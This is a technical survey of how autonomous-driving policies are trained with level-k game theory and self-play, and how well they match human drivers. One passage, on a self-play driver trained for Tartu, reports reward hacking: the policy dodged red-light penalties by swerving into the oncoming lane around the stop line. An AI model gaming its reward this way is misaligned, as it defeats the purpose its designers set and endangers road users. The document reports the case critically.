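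*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison, between choosing a level and training against a mixture of levels, in a pursuit game. Two pursuers try to catch an evader on a grid with obstacles that sometimes hide it. The evader's level, from 0 to 8, is fixed for each game and unknown to the pursuers. One network learned by reinforcement learning which of nine trained policies, one for each evader level, the pursuers should use at each step. A second network learned to control the pursuers' movements directly against the same evaders. Both reached about the same final performance, but the first needed 60 percent fewer training steps. That count excludes the steps used to train the nine policies, though both networks needed the level-k hierarchy to supply their opponents.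 If driving is similar, choosing among ready-made policies speeds up training without making the finished driver much better.

### Estimating another driver's level

A car with a memory can watch another driver for a few seconds and use Bayes' rule to estimate that driver's level. Suppose that, when someone noses in, a level-1 driver brakes with probability 0.7 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.2. If both levels seem equally likely at first, seeing the driver brake once raises the probability of level 1 to 78 percent (0.7 divided by 0.9), and seeing the driver brake again raises it to 92 percent. Trained level-k policies supply the braking probabilities for each level.

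Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, combine this rule with a planner that looks three seconds ahead. The planner starts by treating the other driver as equally likely to be level 1 or level 2, and updates these probabilities after every action. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward among those with at least a 99 percent chance of keeping a safe distance. As in the merge game, the level-0 driver is aggressive, which makes level 1 cautious and level 2 aggressive. In a simulated highway merge, the ego vehicle enters ahead of a level-1 driver and behind a level-2 driver. The paper's illustrative examples involve only one other car and don't include crash statistics.

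There are figures for a simpler version at a roundabout. Tian, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, reduce the levels to a cautious type and an aggressive type, since their level-0 and level-2 drivers behave much alike. The controller keeps an estimate P of the probability that the other driver is aggressive. It updates P only in situations where the two types would act differently:

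- P ← 0.4P + 0.6 after an aggressive action,
- P ← 0.4P after a cautious action.

If P is at least 0.5, the controller plans as if the other driver were certainly aggressive, and otherwise as if the driver were certainly cautious.

In 93.4 percent of 1,000 simulations against the two types, the cars got through without colliding, deadlocking or leaving their lanes. Seven people then each drove the other car from a keyboard ten times, and 62 of the 70 trials (88.6 percent) succeeded. In one trial, the person sped up to go first, then changed their mind. The controller slowed down, revised its estimate and went ahead.

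The controller can switch plans that quickly because its choice depends only on the last informative action. Whatever P was before, one aggressive action takes it to 0.6 or more, and one cautious action takes it to 0.4 or less. A smaller update to P would make the controller steadier, but slower to respond when a person changes their mind.

Neither of these systems handles more than one other car. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019) extends the approach to several others, with a separate estimate for each. Most of the computation is done in advance so that the car can respond in time. This partly answers Köprülü and Yildiz's objection that estimating levels is impractical in crowded traffic.

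### Why the matching response can be wrong

The roundabout controller finds the most likely type and responds to that type alone, which can be a mistake even when the probabilities are exactly right. In the two-car merge game, suppose the other driver has an 80 percent chance of being level 1 and a 20 percent chance of being level 2. A level-1 driver will yield, so the best response to the most likely type is to go. But going has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, while yielding has an expected payoff of −0.8. The ego vehicle should yield, because the less likely outcome is so much worse. A planner that weighs both possibilities, as Li, Li and colleagues' does, avoids this error.

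Kalanther and colleagues measured how much the error hurt performance in their pursuit game. They trained two classifiers to guess the evader's level at each step, and the pursuers then used the policy trained against that level. One classifier learned from recorded games in which the pursuers never switched policy, and the other from games in which its own guesses controlled the switching. The network that learned its choices from reward alone scored 19.8 percent higher than the first classifier and 11.2 percent higher than the second. Late in the game, the network used the policy that matched the evader's true level no more often than random choice would have.

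When the pursuers used one of the nine policies from start to finish, the one matching the evader's level won 32 percent more often on average than the others. The trouble came from switching partway through a game, which could lead to situations that did not occur in the matching policy's training. To check this, Kalanther and colleagues revealed the evader's true level at a certain step and had the pursuers use the matching policy from then on. The later the reveal, the worse the pursuers did, and after a long enough delay they did worse than the reward-trained network, which never received the level.

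The same could happen on a road if a car switches to its level-3 policy halfway through a merge that its level-1 policy began. But driving differs importantly from pursuit because two drivers at a merge both want to avoid a crash, whereas an evader always wants the pursuers to fail.

### Levels between the whole numbers

So far, every driver has belonged to one of a few types. Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, point out that this leaves large gaps. If a level-0 driver turns right with probability 0.8 in some situation and a level-1 driver with probability 0.15, neither matches a person who turns right with probability 0.4. Yaldiz and Yildiz fill the gaps with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing smooth curves through known points. Here the points are the action probabilities of levels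 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the curves give a policy for any level in between, such as 1.3.

They compared these policies with recorded drivers on the US 101 highway and counted a situation as successfully modelled if a statistical test found no significant difference between the model's actions and the driver's.

| Levels | What the simulated drivers observe | Situations successfully modelled |
|---|---|---|
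| Whole numbers | Rough categories | 34.75% |
| Whole numbers | Exact distances and speeds | 72.72% |
| Any number from 0 to 3 | Rough categories | 80.30% |

Most of the fitted levels were below 1.75, most commonly between 1.1 and 1.5. The improvement is large, but Yaldiz and Yildiz acknowledge that part of it is automatic, because an infinite set of policies can fit more behaviour than four can. They also search for the best level separately in each situation, so the same person may be level 0.4 in one and level 1.3 in the next. The level is known only after the person has acted, so a car using these levels would still have to predict them.

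Yaldiz and Yildiz also prove that the best response to a mixture of whole-number levels is the level just above the most common one. That would justify the roundabout controller's approach, but the proof assumes that a driver scores 1 for meeting a driver exactly one level below and 0 for meeting anyone else, so a deadlock and a crash count the same. With the merge game's payoffs, the 80–20 example above contradicts the rule.

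### Adapting to pedestrians

A car can also adjust its policy during an encounter instead of choosing from a fixed set. In *Cognitive Level-k Meta-Learning for Safe and Pedestrian-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Lei and Zhu (2022) try this with a pedestrian who steps into the road 30 metres ahead of the car. They use three types of level-0 pedestrian: one moves at random and sometimes backwards, one walks at 5 kilometres per hour and one at 3. In meta-learning, a program trains on several related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to the one it meets. The car starts with a general policy and makes small corrections to its network while driving, using stored training data for the pedestrian's estimated type.

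The adapting car had fewer collisions and reached its destination sooner than a car with ordinary reinforcement learning. But in these tests, Lei and Zhu told the car which type of pedestrian it was facing. The results support the corrections, but don't show whether the car could identify the pedestrian's type in time to make them.

They also trained a level-1 pedestrian who responds to the car, and the results followed the same pattern as in the on-ramp experiment. The level-1 car did much worse with this pedestrian than with the level-0 ones, but improved clearly after 1,000 more episodes of training made it a level-2 car.

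### Levels inside a predictive model

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses levels without training any level-k traffic. Its system, GTR2L, learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next if the car takes a given action. The level-0 model predicts the next state of the traffic and the danger of a collision or a traffic-light violation. The level-1 model predicts the same things but also takes the level-0 prediction as input, and each higher level builds on the one below. GTR2L combines the predicted danger and its own uncertainty into a measure of risk, and learns to earn reward while keeping that risk below a limit. When it is uncertain, it looks fewer steps ahead and keeps a larger distance from other cars. *ReWAM* also bases its level-k responses on a shared world model.

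Across four simulated city and highway routes, GTR2L succeeded in 96 percent of episodes and collided in 4 percent, compared with 92 and 7 percent for the next-best method. In two more dangerous situations, a left turn across traffic with pedestrians and a highway with sudden stops and cut-ins, it succeeded more often than ten licensed drivers using a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

It is harder to tell how much the levels contribute. On the longest route, the full system had a collision rate of 6.0 percent near the end of training. Hu and colleagues report that removing the level-k reasoning increased this by 5 percent, which probably means five percentage points. That would be a large effect, but the higher levels also add stages of prediction, and their training does not require them to represent another driver's reasoning. The simulators' built-in drivers controlled the surrounding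 cars and did not reason in levels, so the extra stages may have helped simply by making the predictions more accurate.

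## Training against drivers that are also learning

Fixed-level and mixed-level training both require someone to write a level-0 driver and decide how many levels to build on it. Self-play requires neither. Every simulated car uses the policy being trained, so the traffic changes whenever the policy does. The method is best known from games such as Go and StarCraft, and since 2025 it has produced some of the highest-scoring drivers in simulation.

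### One policy for every car

A single neural network drives all the cars. Most recent systems train it with PPO, in rounds:

1. The network receives each car's view of the scene, along with that car's destination, and chooses an action for each car separately. All the cars then move at once, and this continues for a set number of steps.
2. Each car collects its own reward. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward a car in a given situation usually goes on to earn. The advantage A of an action is the difference between how things turned out and that estimate.
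3. The program pools the decisions of all the cars and adjusts the network to raise the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A). Here ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 20 percent likelier brings no further benefit in that round.
4. The updated network takes over every car. The program throws away the old experience, which came from traffic that no longer exists, and starts again.

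Fixed-level training looks for the policy π that maximizes J(π, σ) while the other drivers' policies σ stay the same. In self-play, σ is always the latest copy of π. Each update moves π a small step towards a best response to the current traffic, and the other drivers then switch to the updated policy.

In the two-car merge, the result of training depends on how far each update moves the policy. Strict levels alternate between going and yielding because each is a complete best response to the level below. Suppose instead that both drivers share a policy and go with probability p. Going has the higher expected payoff only if the other driver goes less than one time in six, so small updates push p towards one sixth from either side. At that value, two drivers crash in 1 of 36 meetings and deadlock in 25 of 36. Their average payoff is −0.83, slightly better than the −1 of two hesitant level-1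 drivers.

That calculation assumes that the two cars can't tell their situations apart, but real cars seldom arrive exactly level. If the shared policy learns that the car slightly ahead goes first, exactly one car goes every time and the average payoff rises to 0.5. Self-play can find such a rule because both drivers learn it together. But "the car slightly behind goes first" would work equally well among copies, and these payoffs don't favour the rule that people use.

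### How the traffic improves with the policy

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum. An untrained network drives at random, so it first learns to stay on the road and avoid crashes. Once the cars stop crashing, they meet at junctions and in queues, where they have to learn who goes first. A frozen level-1 driver, by contrast, presents the same difficulties throughout training.

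Albaba and Yildiz also trained only one of their 126 cars at a time, while self-play could learn from the experience of all of them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) gives this extra experience as one of two benefits of having the learner control every car. The other is that the changing traffic keeps producing encounters that are rare in recordings of human driving.

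The drawback is that the policy trains only with drivers like itself. If it never learns to edge into a gap, no car in training will edge in front of it. Because the other drivers keep changing, training is also non-stationary, a problem that training against frozen policies avoids.

### Gigaflow and reward conditioning

The largest published demonstration uses Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the paper's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000. It used eight synthetic maps, no human driving data and no scripted situations. Cars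 started in random places and had to reach random destinations.

Most of that driving was uneventful and taught the network little. The program therefore discarded up to 80 percent of the decisions, keeping those whose results differed most from the critic's estimate.

If all the cars had wanted the same things, the traffic would have been very uniform. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this with reward conditioning. A car's reward is a weighted sum,

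R = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … ,

whose terms cover reaching the destination, collisions, keeping to the lane, red lights, stop signs and harsh manoeuvres. Each car gets its own random weights, which the network receives as inputs. A car with a low weight on red lights learns to run them when it is in a hurry. Some cars drive cautiously, and a rare few will drive against the flow of traffic. The same network also controls trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and after training an engineer can select a driving style by setting the weights.

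No car can see another car's weights, so each has to cope with a range of hidden driver types, as the learner does in mixed-level training. Here, though, the drivers differ in their priorities rather than in how many steps they reason. They also all learned from shared experience, so an aggressive driver and a cautious one may still follow the same unwritten rules about who goes first.

Random weights don't guarantee varied driving, but *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) found that they do have an effect in a similar system. The collision weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1. In 49 percent of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a weight below 0.1, compared with about 19 percent expected for random pairs. The weight for leaving the road mattered less, and raising it above 0.25 made no difference.

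### What Gigaflow's scores measure

One of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' tests resembles the merge described at the start. An obstruction closes all but one lane of a highway, and every car has to move into the open lane. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. At around five billion, they began to merge, although those in the far lane still had little success. By 100 billion, every car got through reliably, but the cars in this test were all copies of one another.

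The trained policy also set records on three outside benchmarks without training on them. It averaged 94.7 out of 100 on routes in the CARLA simulator, and scored 93.8 on nuPlan and 99.16 on Waymax, two benchmarks built from recordings of real traffic. It had 202 collisions in about 45,000 nuPlan and Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In many of the others, two road users already overlapped at the start, or a simulated car swerved into the policy's car.

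The policy never trained with the benchmarks' traffic, so these results do test it among unfamiliar drivers. However, those drivers were rule-based programs, not people. In nuPlan and Waymax, the roads and starting positions came from recordings, and versions of the IDM then controlled the other vehicles. CARLA's traffic is also rule-based.

The policy drove more than three million kilometres between incidents in traffic made up entirely of its own copies, all with weights that put safety first. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but they share the road with strangers, some of them reckless. The result shows that the copies rarely have incidents with one another, which is useful in a traffic simulator, but it is not an estimate of how often the policy would crash among human drivers.

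### Self-play in recorded scenes

A self-play system can also take its starting positions from real traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One shared policy controls up to 64 cars in a scene. Each car starts where a human driver started and must reach that driver's end point without colliding or leaving the road. The policy's input covers 50 metres around the car, and the policy has no memory. The network has about 50,000 parameters, compared with Gigaflow's six million, and was trained for a day on one graphics processor.

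On 10,000 scenes kept out of training, 99.81 percent of the cars reached their goals, 0.44 percent collided and 0.31 percent left the road. Many of those cars were parked or nearly at their goals from the start. Without them, the figures are 99.4, 0.5 and 0.6 percent. The number of training scenes mattered, and with 10,000 or more, the policy did about as well in new scenes as in those it had trained on.

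Small error rates per car add up in crowded scenes, and something went wrong in about 9 percent of the test scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate one crash per half hour of driving, which is far worse than a human driver. Many of the scenes with the highest collision rates required one car to let another pass or make room for it. The reward may contribute to this, because reaching the goal adds 1, a collision subtracts only 0.75, and a car may continue after crashing. A car that crashes once and still arrives can therefore score higher than one that waits safely and runs out of time.

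In the test scenes, as in training, the policy drove all the moving cars. The test therefore measures how well the policy handles new roads and starting positions, but not how well it handles new drivers. The policy also did poorly when the situations were too unfamiliar. When Cornelisse and colleagues moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, only 53.5 percent of the cars reached them. Fifteen minutes of further training on those scenes raised this to 100 percent.

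### What the 2026 systems add

Gigaflow's policy receives exact positions and speeds, whereas a real car starts from camera images. Rowe and colleagues move from exact data to camera images in stages. They first train a teacher by self-play on exact data, much as in Gigaflow. A student network then drives every car in a simple world of boxes and lines, receiving only what a camera would capture. From the states the student reaches, the teacher takes over in a parallel simulation, and the student learns to match the teacher's path. Finally, they retrain only the part of the student that interprets images, using real photographs paired with simulated views.

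In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator reconstructed from real drives, a simple planner trained with self-play scored 33.2, against 20.7 for the same type of planner trained to imitate people. The difference was smaller for a more elaborate planner, 38.5 against 35.7, and on the hardest scenarios that planner did worse with self-play than with imitation (21.6 against 32.5). Policies improved steadily with more self-play training.

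Wu and colleagues built TerraZero to make self-play traffic more varied. They object that Gigaflow's roads contain no construction zones, crash scenes or jaywalkers. TerraZero adds these to real maps, along with cars that follow hand-written rules, and uses "population play" so that the learner doesn't meet only identical drivers. A single policy led both the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive situations. The policy learned without human demonstrations, but its training wasn't pure self-play because some of the other road users were written by hand.

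Some of the same researchers have since given each type of road user its own goals and way of moving. In *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), cars, pedestrians and cyclists learn together. The resulting traffic scored 0.631 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.619 for Gigaflow. It scored only 0.604 when all road users had the same rewards and dynamics, so learning together was evidently not enough to produce the higher score.

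### Rules that copies don't need

Sisask and colleagues trained a self-play driver on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, intending it for the city's streets. Their drivers did much worse than Gigaflow in CARLA, scoring about 30 against Gigaflow's 93 on one set of routes. Their networks were a tenth of the size and had far less training (57 years of simulated driving for the better-studied one). Too little training may explain some of the failures, but others are harder to explain that way.

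In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, a traffic light is a coloured stop line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car is penalised for crossing it on red. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by pulling into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators have different rules for what counts as running a light. Gigaflow, whose lights apparently work in much the same way, had very few violations, and Sisask and colleagues can't explain why.

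Their stop-line test is more informative about self-play itself. It used 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. A stop line required the side-road car to give way. The policy drove both cars and never had a collision, but the main-road car gave way in 59 percent of encounters. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter.

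The copies had solved the merge problem with their own rule instead of the one painted on the road, which the reward gave them no incentive to obey. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, but in most of these encounters it would have gone first.

Other failures suggest that the policy relies on other drivers to cooperate. In CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to overtake when a car was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way. In training, the oncoming car would have been another copy of the policy, which might have given way. In about a tenth of the failures that Sisask and colleagues reviewed in Waymax, the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

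Pedestrians did not learn but followed fixed paths, and the policy stopped for only 39 percent of those waiting at a crossing. Better rewards could fix some of these problems, including the trick with the oncoming lane. Other rules are hard to express as a reward, and for those Sisask and colleagues suggest adding human data, as *SPACeR* (2025) and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) do.

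### The same simulator with and without self-play

Self-play's contribution is hard to isolate in these systems, because they also differ in maps, rewards, networks and computing power. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, comes closest to a direct comparison. It trains one driver among fixed traffic and others by self-play, using the same simulator and PPO objective.

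Each simulated world starts from a moment in nuPlan's recordings. For the first driver, only the ego vehicle learns. In half of the worlds, the other road users replay their recorded movements, and in the other half, the vehicles follow an approximate IDM. A few cars may brake hard without warning. Since none of this traffic reasons about the ego vehicle, the learned policy is roughly a level-1 driver. In the self-play version, the policy also controls up to ten nearby vehicles, while the rest still follow the IDM or their recordings.

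The Xiaomi team tested the drivers on three sets of 15-second nuPlan scenarios, once with replayed traffic and once with IDM vehicles that react. The table shows the best of four self-play variants. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress, comfort and compliance with rules.

| Test set | Surrounding traffic | Learner among fixed traffic | Self-play learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118 scenarios) | Replayed | 95.16 | 95.09 |
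| Val14 | IDM | 94.25 | 93.92 |
| Test14-hard (272 scenarios) | Replayed | 89.97 | 90.04 |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 89.18 | 88.96 |
| Test14-random (261 scenarios) | Replayed | 94.50 | 95.04 |
| Test14-random | IDM | 95.00 | 95.63 |
| **Mean** | | **93.01** | **93.11** |

The best self-play driver and the fixed-traffic driver each win three of the six tests, and their means differ by a tenth of a point. Self-play's largest lead, 0.63 points on the last test, is equivalent to turning fewer than two of the 261 scenarios from complete failures into perfect scores. The other three self-play variants averaged between 92.24 and 92.40, below the fixed-traffic driver, so the self-play variants differ from each other by much more than the best of them differs from the fixed-traffic driver. *DriveZero* concludes that self-play works but has no consistent advantage, and these results support that conclusion.

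The two drivers did not train for the same length of time. The self-play runs lasted 4,800 updates and the fixed-traffic run 2,400, but each self-play update used a quarter as many worlds (49,152 instead of 196,608). If both used the same number of steps per update, self-play had half as much simulated time. However, up to 11 cars in each self-play world were using the policy. If all of them supplied experience, the self-play learner had up to five and a half times as many decisions to learn from. The comparison therefore can't establish which method learns faster. There is also no 4,800-update run with fixed traffic, so it is unclear whether that driver would have kept improving.

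The best self-play variant also trained without the suddenly braking cars that were part of the fixed-traffic setup. Using the highest score of four variants tends to make self-play look slightly better than it is. Each variant has only one score, so we can't tell how much a score would change if the team repeated the run.

The choice of test matters more than any of this. One driver trained entirely among replayed and IDM traffic and was tested in the same kinds of traffic, yet self-play did as well there. The Xiaomi team argues that nuPlan hides the benefit of self-play because IDM vehicles don't reward more natural interaction. That is plausible, since nuPlan's IDM vehicles follow the centre of their lane and never negotiate for space as drivers do in a dense merge. But the same argument weakens some of the evidence for self-play, because if nuPlan scores don't measure better interaction,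 Gigaflow's record there doesn't demonstrate it either. The driver trained among replayed and IDM traffic beat Gigaflow's 93.8 on the test they share, although it had trained on nuPlan's own scenes and Gigaflow had not.

The comparison shows that a driver can reach the top of this benchmark without self-play. It can't show whether self-play prepares a driver better for driving among people, and it doesn't include a level-2 driver or one trained among several levels. A more informative test would put all of these drivers in traffic that none of them had trained with. Research has begun to move in that direction, with a behaviour benchmark for generalization and further training for self-play policies in *CounterPlay* (2026).

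Xiaomi nevertheless chose self-play for its real cars. The team reasons that replayed and rule-based vehicles don't respond to the ego vehicle as real drivers do, and that the policy learns from more natural interactions when it also controls the other cars. A small fleet now uses a version trained on the company's own recordings, and one of the cars drove itself along a crowded city road in a demonstration. The report doesn't include a comparable road test of a driver trained among fixed traffic.

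## Do assumed reasoning levels match human drivers?

Fixed-level training assumes that human drivers reason at the levels researchers choose. Researchers stop at level 2 or 3 because people in laboratory games rarely reason further. If this also holds on the road, an ego vehicle can practise among realistic drivers without recorded driving data. Otherwise, training is still stable and predictable, but the ego vehicle learns a best response to behaviour that real drivers don't show. Self-play doesn't need this assumption, but its policies must still work among human drivers, so some researchers now add recorded driving to it.

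Comparing the model with recordings of real drivers doesn't test the number of reasoning steps alone, because a level-2 driver's behavior also depends on the level-0 rule and the reward. A mismatch could come from any of the three. A good match can also be misleading, because errors in two of them may cancel out.

### Four thousand drivers on two highways

Albaba and Yildiz compared their trained drivers with recordings of two Californian highways during rush hour. The US-101 recording has 2,168 drivers between 7:50 and 8:05 a.m., and the I-80 recording has 1,835 drivers between 5:00 and 5:15 p.m. The US-101 data helped set the distance categories and the strength of each action, but the training never used the drivers' choices. The I-80 data played no part in building the model. This strengthens the comparison, because overfitting can't explain a match with data the model was never fitted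 to.

For each traffic situation, or state, that a driver was in at least three times, they compared how frequently the driver chose each of the seven actions with the trained policy's probability of choosing it. They called the state "successfully modelled" if a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject the policy.

The test puts the actions in a fixed order and adds up their probabilities from first to last. This gives one running total for the policy, H(x), and one for the driver, S(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

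D = max |H(x) − S(x)|.

The test then calculates how often a driver who followed the policy would produce a gap at least this large in the same number of visits. If this would happen less than 5 percent of the time, the test rejects the policy for that state.

The table shows the share of states that passed, averaged over all drivers. The last column, calculated from the differences that Albaba and Yildiz report, is for a baseline policy that gives all seven actions the same probability.

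| Recording | Minimum visits to a state | Level-k, exact distances | Level-k, rough categories | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-101 | 3 | 76.7% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| US-101 | 5 | 72.7% | 34.8% | 20.5% |
| I-80 | 3 | 71.5% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| I-80 | 5 | 64.5% | 41.9% | 6.3% |

Albaba and Yildiz conclude from the top-row figures for each highway, 77 and 72 percent, that their policies are strong candidates for representing how real drivers react.

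### What a pass means after three visits

A pass means only that the data don't contradict the policy, as Albaba and Yildiz acknowledge, and three visits to a state are too few to rule out many policies. Suppose a policy accelerates 40 percent of the time in some state, and a driver accelerates on all three visits. The policy would produce that result 6.4 percent of the time (0.4³), so the test can't reject it, although the driver may accelerate there every time. Even with five visits, the test can't reject a policy that accelerates 55 percent of the time when the driver accelerates on every visit.

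The order in which the actions are listed also affects the result. Suppose "hold speed" is in the middle of the list, with the braking actions and one lane change before it and the accelerating actions and the other lane change after it. If a driver holds speed on all five visits, the test does not reject the random policy, because the largest gap is 3/7 and a random driver produces one at least that large more than 6 percent of the time. If "hold speed" comes first, the gap is 6/7 and the test easily rejects the random policy. The test suits quantities with a natural order, such as acceleration, but lane changes have no natural place in that order.

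Albaba and Yildiz also measure how far the policy's action probabilities differed from the driver's in the states that passed. For the exact-distance policies on US-101, with at least three visits, the difference is 0.71. They define it as an average over the actions, but an average over seven actions can't exceed 0.29, so the figure is presumably a sum, which can go up to 2. If so, the policy and the driver put roughly 35 percent of the probability on different actions, even in the states that passed. Some difference is unavoidable when a driver's frequencies come from three or four choices.

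Comparing the policies with a random baseline gives a better idea of what they achieve, and it shows that the level-k drivers clearly capture something about how people drive. On US-101, the random policy's score drops far more than those of the exact-distance policies when the test is made stricter by requiring five visits instead of three. On I-80, the lead over random is about 58 points.

But a random driver is a very weak baseline, since it brakes hard as often as it holds its speed. Albaba and Yildiz chose it because a fair comparison requires a model that assigns probabilities to the same seven actions. A policy that ignores the traffic and chooses each action as often as the recorded drivers did overall would also meet that requirement. So would a policy trained with the same reward among randomly driven cars. If either did nearly as well as the level-k policies, the assumed reasoning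 levels would explain little of the match with human drivers.

The table gives some reason to doubt that the assumed levels match human drivers. The two kinds of level-k driver have the same levels, level-0 rule and reward, but differ in how precisely they observe the cars around them. On US-101, with the three-visit minimum, the drivers with rough categories beat random choice by only six points, while those with exact distances beat it by 43. How well a theory of people's reasoning about each other fits should not depend this much on the precision of the inputs. The percentages also aren't broken down by level, so they don't show whether the drivers on these roads were mostly at level 1, 2 or 3.

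### Turning across traffic

Drivers turning at a junction have to judge what someone else will do more often than drivers in highway traffic, who mostly follow the car ahead. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compares several theories of driving at a busy urban intersection, using data on about 4,000 road users and 44,000 decision points.

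Their conclusion differs between versions. In the version for a 2021 conference, the best account of how drivers chose manoeuvres was a Nash equilibrium in which drivers make errors. The latest version, from June 2024, reports that a level-k model fits best, with a level-0 driver who simply follows the traffic rules. An earlier version had two families of level-k model and the later one has three, so the best-fitting model apparently comes from the added family. That addition can't fully explain the change, because in the full results for 30 models in Sarkar (2022), *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, the Nash model also fits slightly worse than comparable versions of the other two families.

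In these models, a driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for an oncoming car or making the turn, and then an exact path and speed. The driver values distance from other vehicles, giving way to pedestrians, and progress. The driver chooses a manoeuvre a, with value u(a), with probability proportional to e^(λu(a)). Albaba and Yildiz use the same formula in training, but write 1/T instead of λ. A higher λ makes the driver more likely to choose the manoeuvre with the highest value.

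The four families differ in what drivers believe about the others.

- **Non-strategic:** drivers act as if everyone else will do what suits them best, or else what suits them worst.
- **Mixed:** some drivers are non-strategic, and the rest respond to non-strategic drivers.
- **Rule-based level-k:** drivers respond to others on the assumption that everyone else obeys the traffic rules.
- **Nash with errors:** drivers choose equilibrium manoeuvres but sometimes make mistakes.

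The rule-based family had the best fit and the highest values of λ. It also predicted new choices best when Sarkar scored the models by the probabilities they gave to the manoeuvres people chose. This is some support for level-k reasoning, and stronger evidence that the choice of level-0 driver matters. Drivers in the mixed family also respond to a simple level 0, but one that is merely optimistic or pessimistic, and they fit people less well. Neither family goes beyond level 1, so the study can't show whether anyone at the intersection was reasoning at level 2.

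It also reports a result that weighs against the idea that people drive strategically. When each model had to predict a single manoeuvre, the model of a driver who just follows the traffic rules was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the model of a driver who responds to rule-followers. Sarkar points out that many of the recorded moments call for no strategy, such as approaching the intersection before deciding whether to turn. That is fair, but the rule-following model also better predicted when people would wait for oncoming vehicles, which is a decision that requires thinking about other drivers. The strategic models better predicted whether a driver would follow the car ahead into the intersection.

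The fit also varied more between situations than between models. For one version of the winning model, λ was about 103 when the light would turn green within ten seconds, and about 15 when it would stay green for at least ten more. Drivers waiting at a red light are easy to predict under almost any theory, but the model was much less precise about drivers with a green light, who have to find a gap.

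### A level-0 driver with two moods

Sarkar later objected to simple level-0 drivers altogether, because people have no obvious reason to follow one crude rule throughout an encounter that lasts several seconds. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) instead gives the level-0 driver two modes and a personal safety threshold. An accommodating driver waits if some way of waiting is safe enough, and otherwise goes. A non-accommodating driver goes if some way of going is safe enough, and otherwise waits. Drivers can switch between modes, for example when they grow impatient.

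A level-1 driver in this framework doesn't know the other driver's threshold but can narrow it down. If the other car goes when it could have waited quite safely, its driver can't be an accommodating one with a low threshold. The level-1 driver rules out every threshold that contradicts the other's actions so far and responds to those that remain. At the level above, a "robust" driver does the same with theories of driving, including equilibrium theories, and chooses the action with the best result under the least favourable remaining theory. Sarkar and colleagues intend this top layer for automated cars, which can't assume that everyone on the road reasons in the same way.

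Tests of the framework used 1,678 encounters between a turning car and an oncoming one, recorded in Canada and Germany. The largest group was 1,103 left turns at the Canadian intersection. The accommodating level-0 driver matched 82 percent of these, and the optimistic level-0 driver matched 33 percent.

The gap is impressive, but an encounter counts as a match if any combination of the two drivers' safety thresholds reproduces what happened. The thresholds can take five values, and the best one is known only afterwards, as with the fractional levels that Yaldiz and Yildiz fitted to highway drivers. The 82 percent therefore measures how much behaviour the model can reproduce rather than how much it can predict. The standard level-k model in the comparison had to meet a stricter condition, because a match required it to assign a probability of at least one half to what the driver did. Sarkar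 and colleagues accept that their level-0 driver is partly descriptive, because they don't model why a driver changes mode.

If the number is accurate, it weakens the case for assuming high levels of reasoning, because a threshold for what feels safe could explain most of these left turns without any reasoning about other people's goals.

### Is it the level or the reward?

A driver may yield because they expect the other car to go or because they dread a crash. In the two-car merge game, let C be the penalty for a crash, which has been 10 so far. Going is the better choice only if the chance that the other driver goes is below 2/(C + 2). At C = 10 this limit is one in six, so a driver who thinks the chance is one half will yield. A driver who thinks the chance is only one in ten will also yield if their penalty for a crash is 38, because the limit is then one in twenty. The two drivers behave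 identically at this merge, even though they disagree about how likely other drivers are to go.

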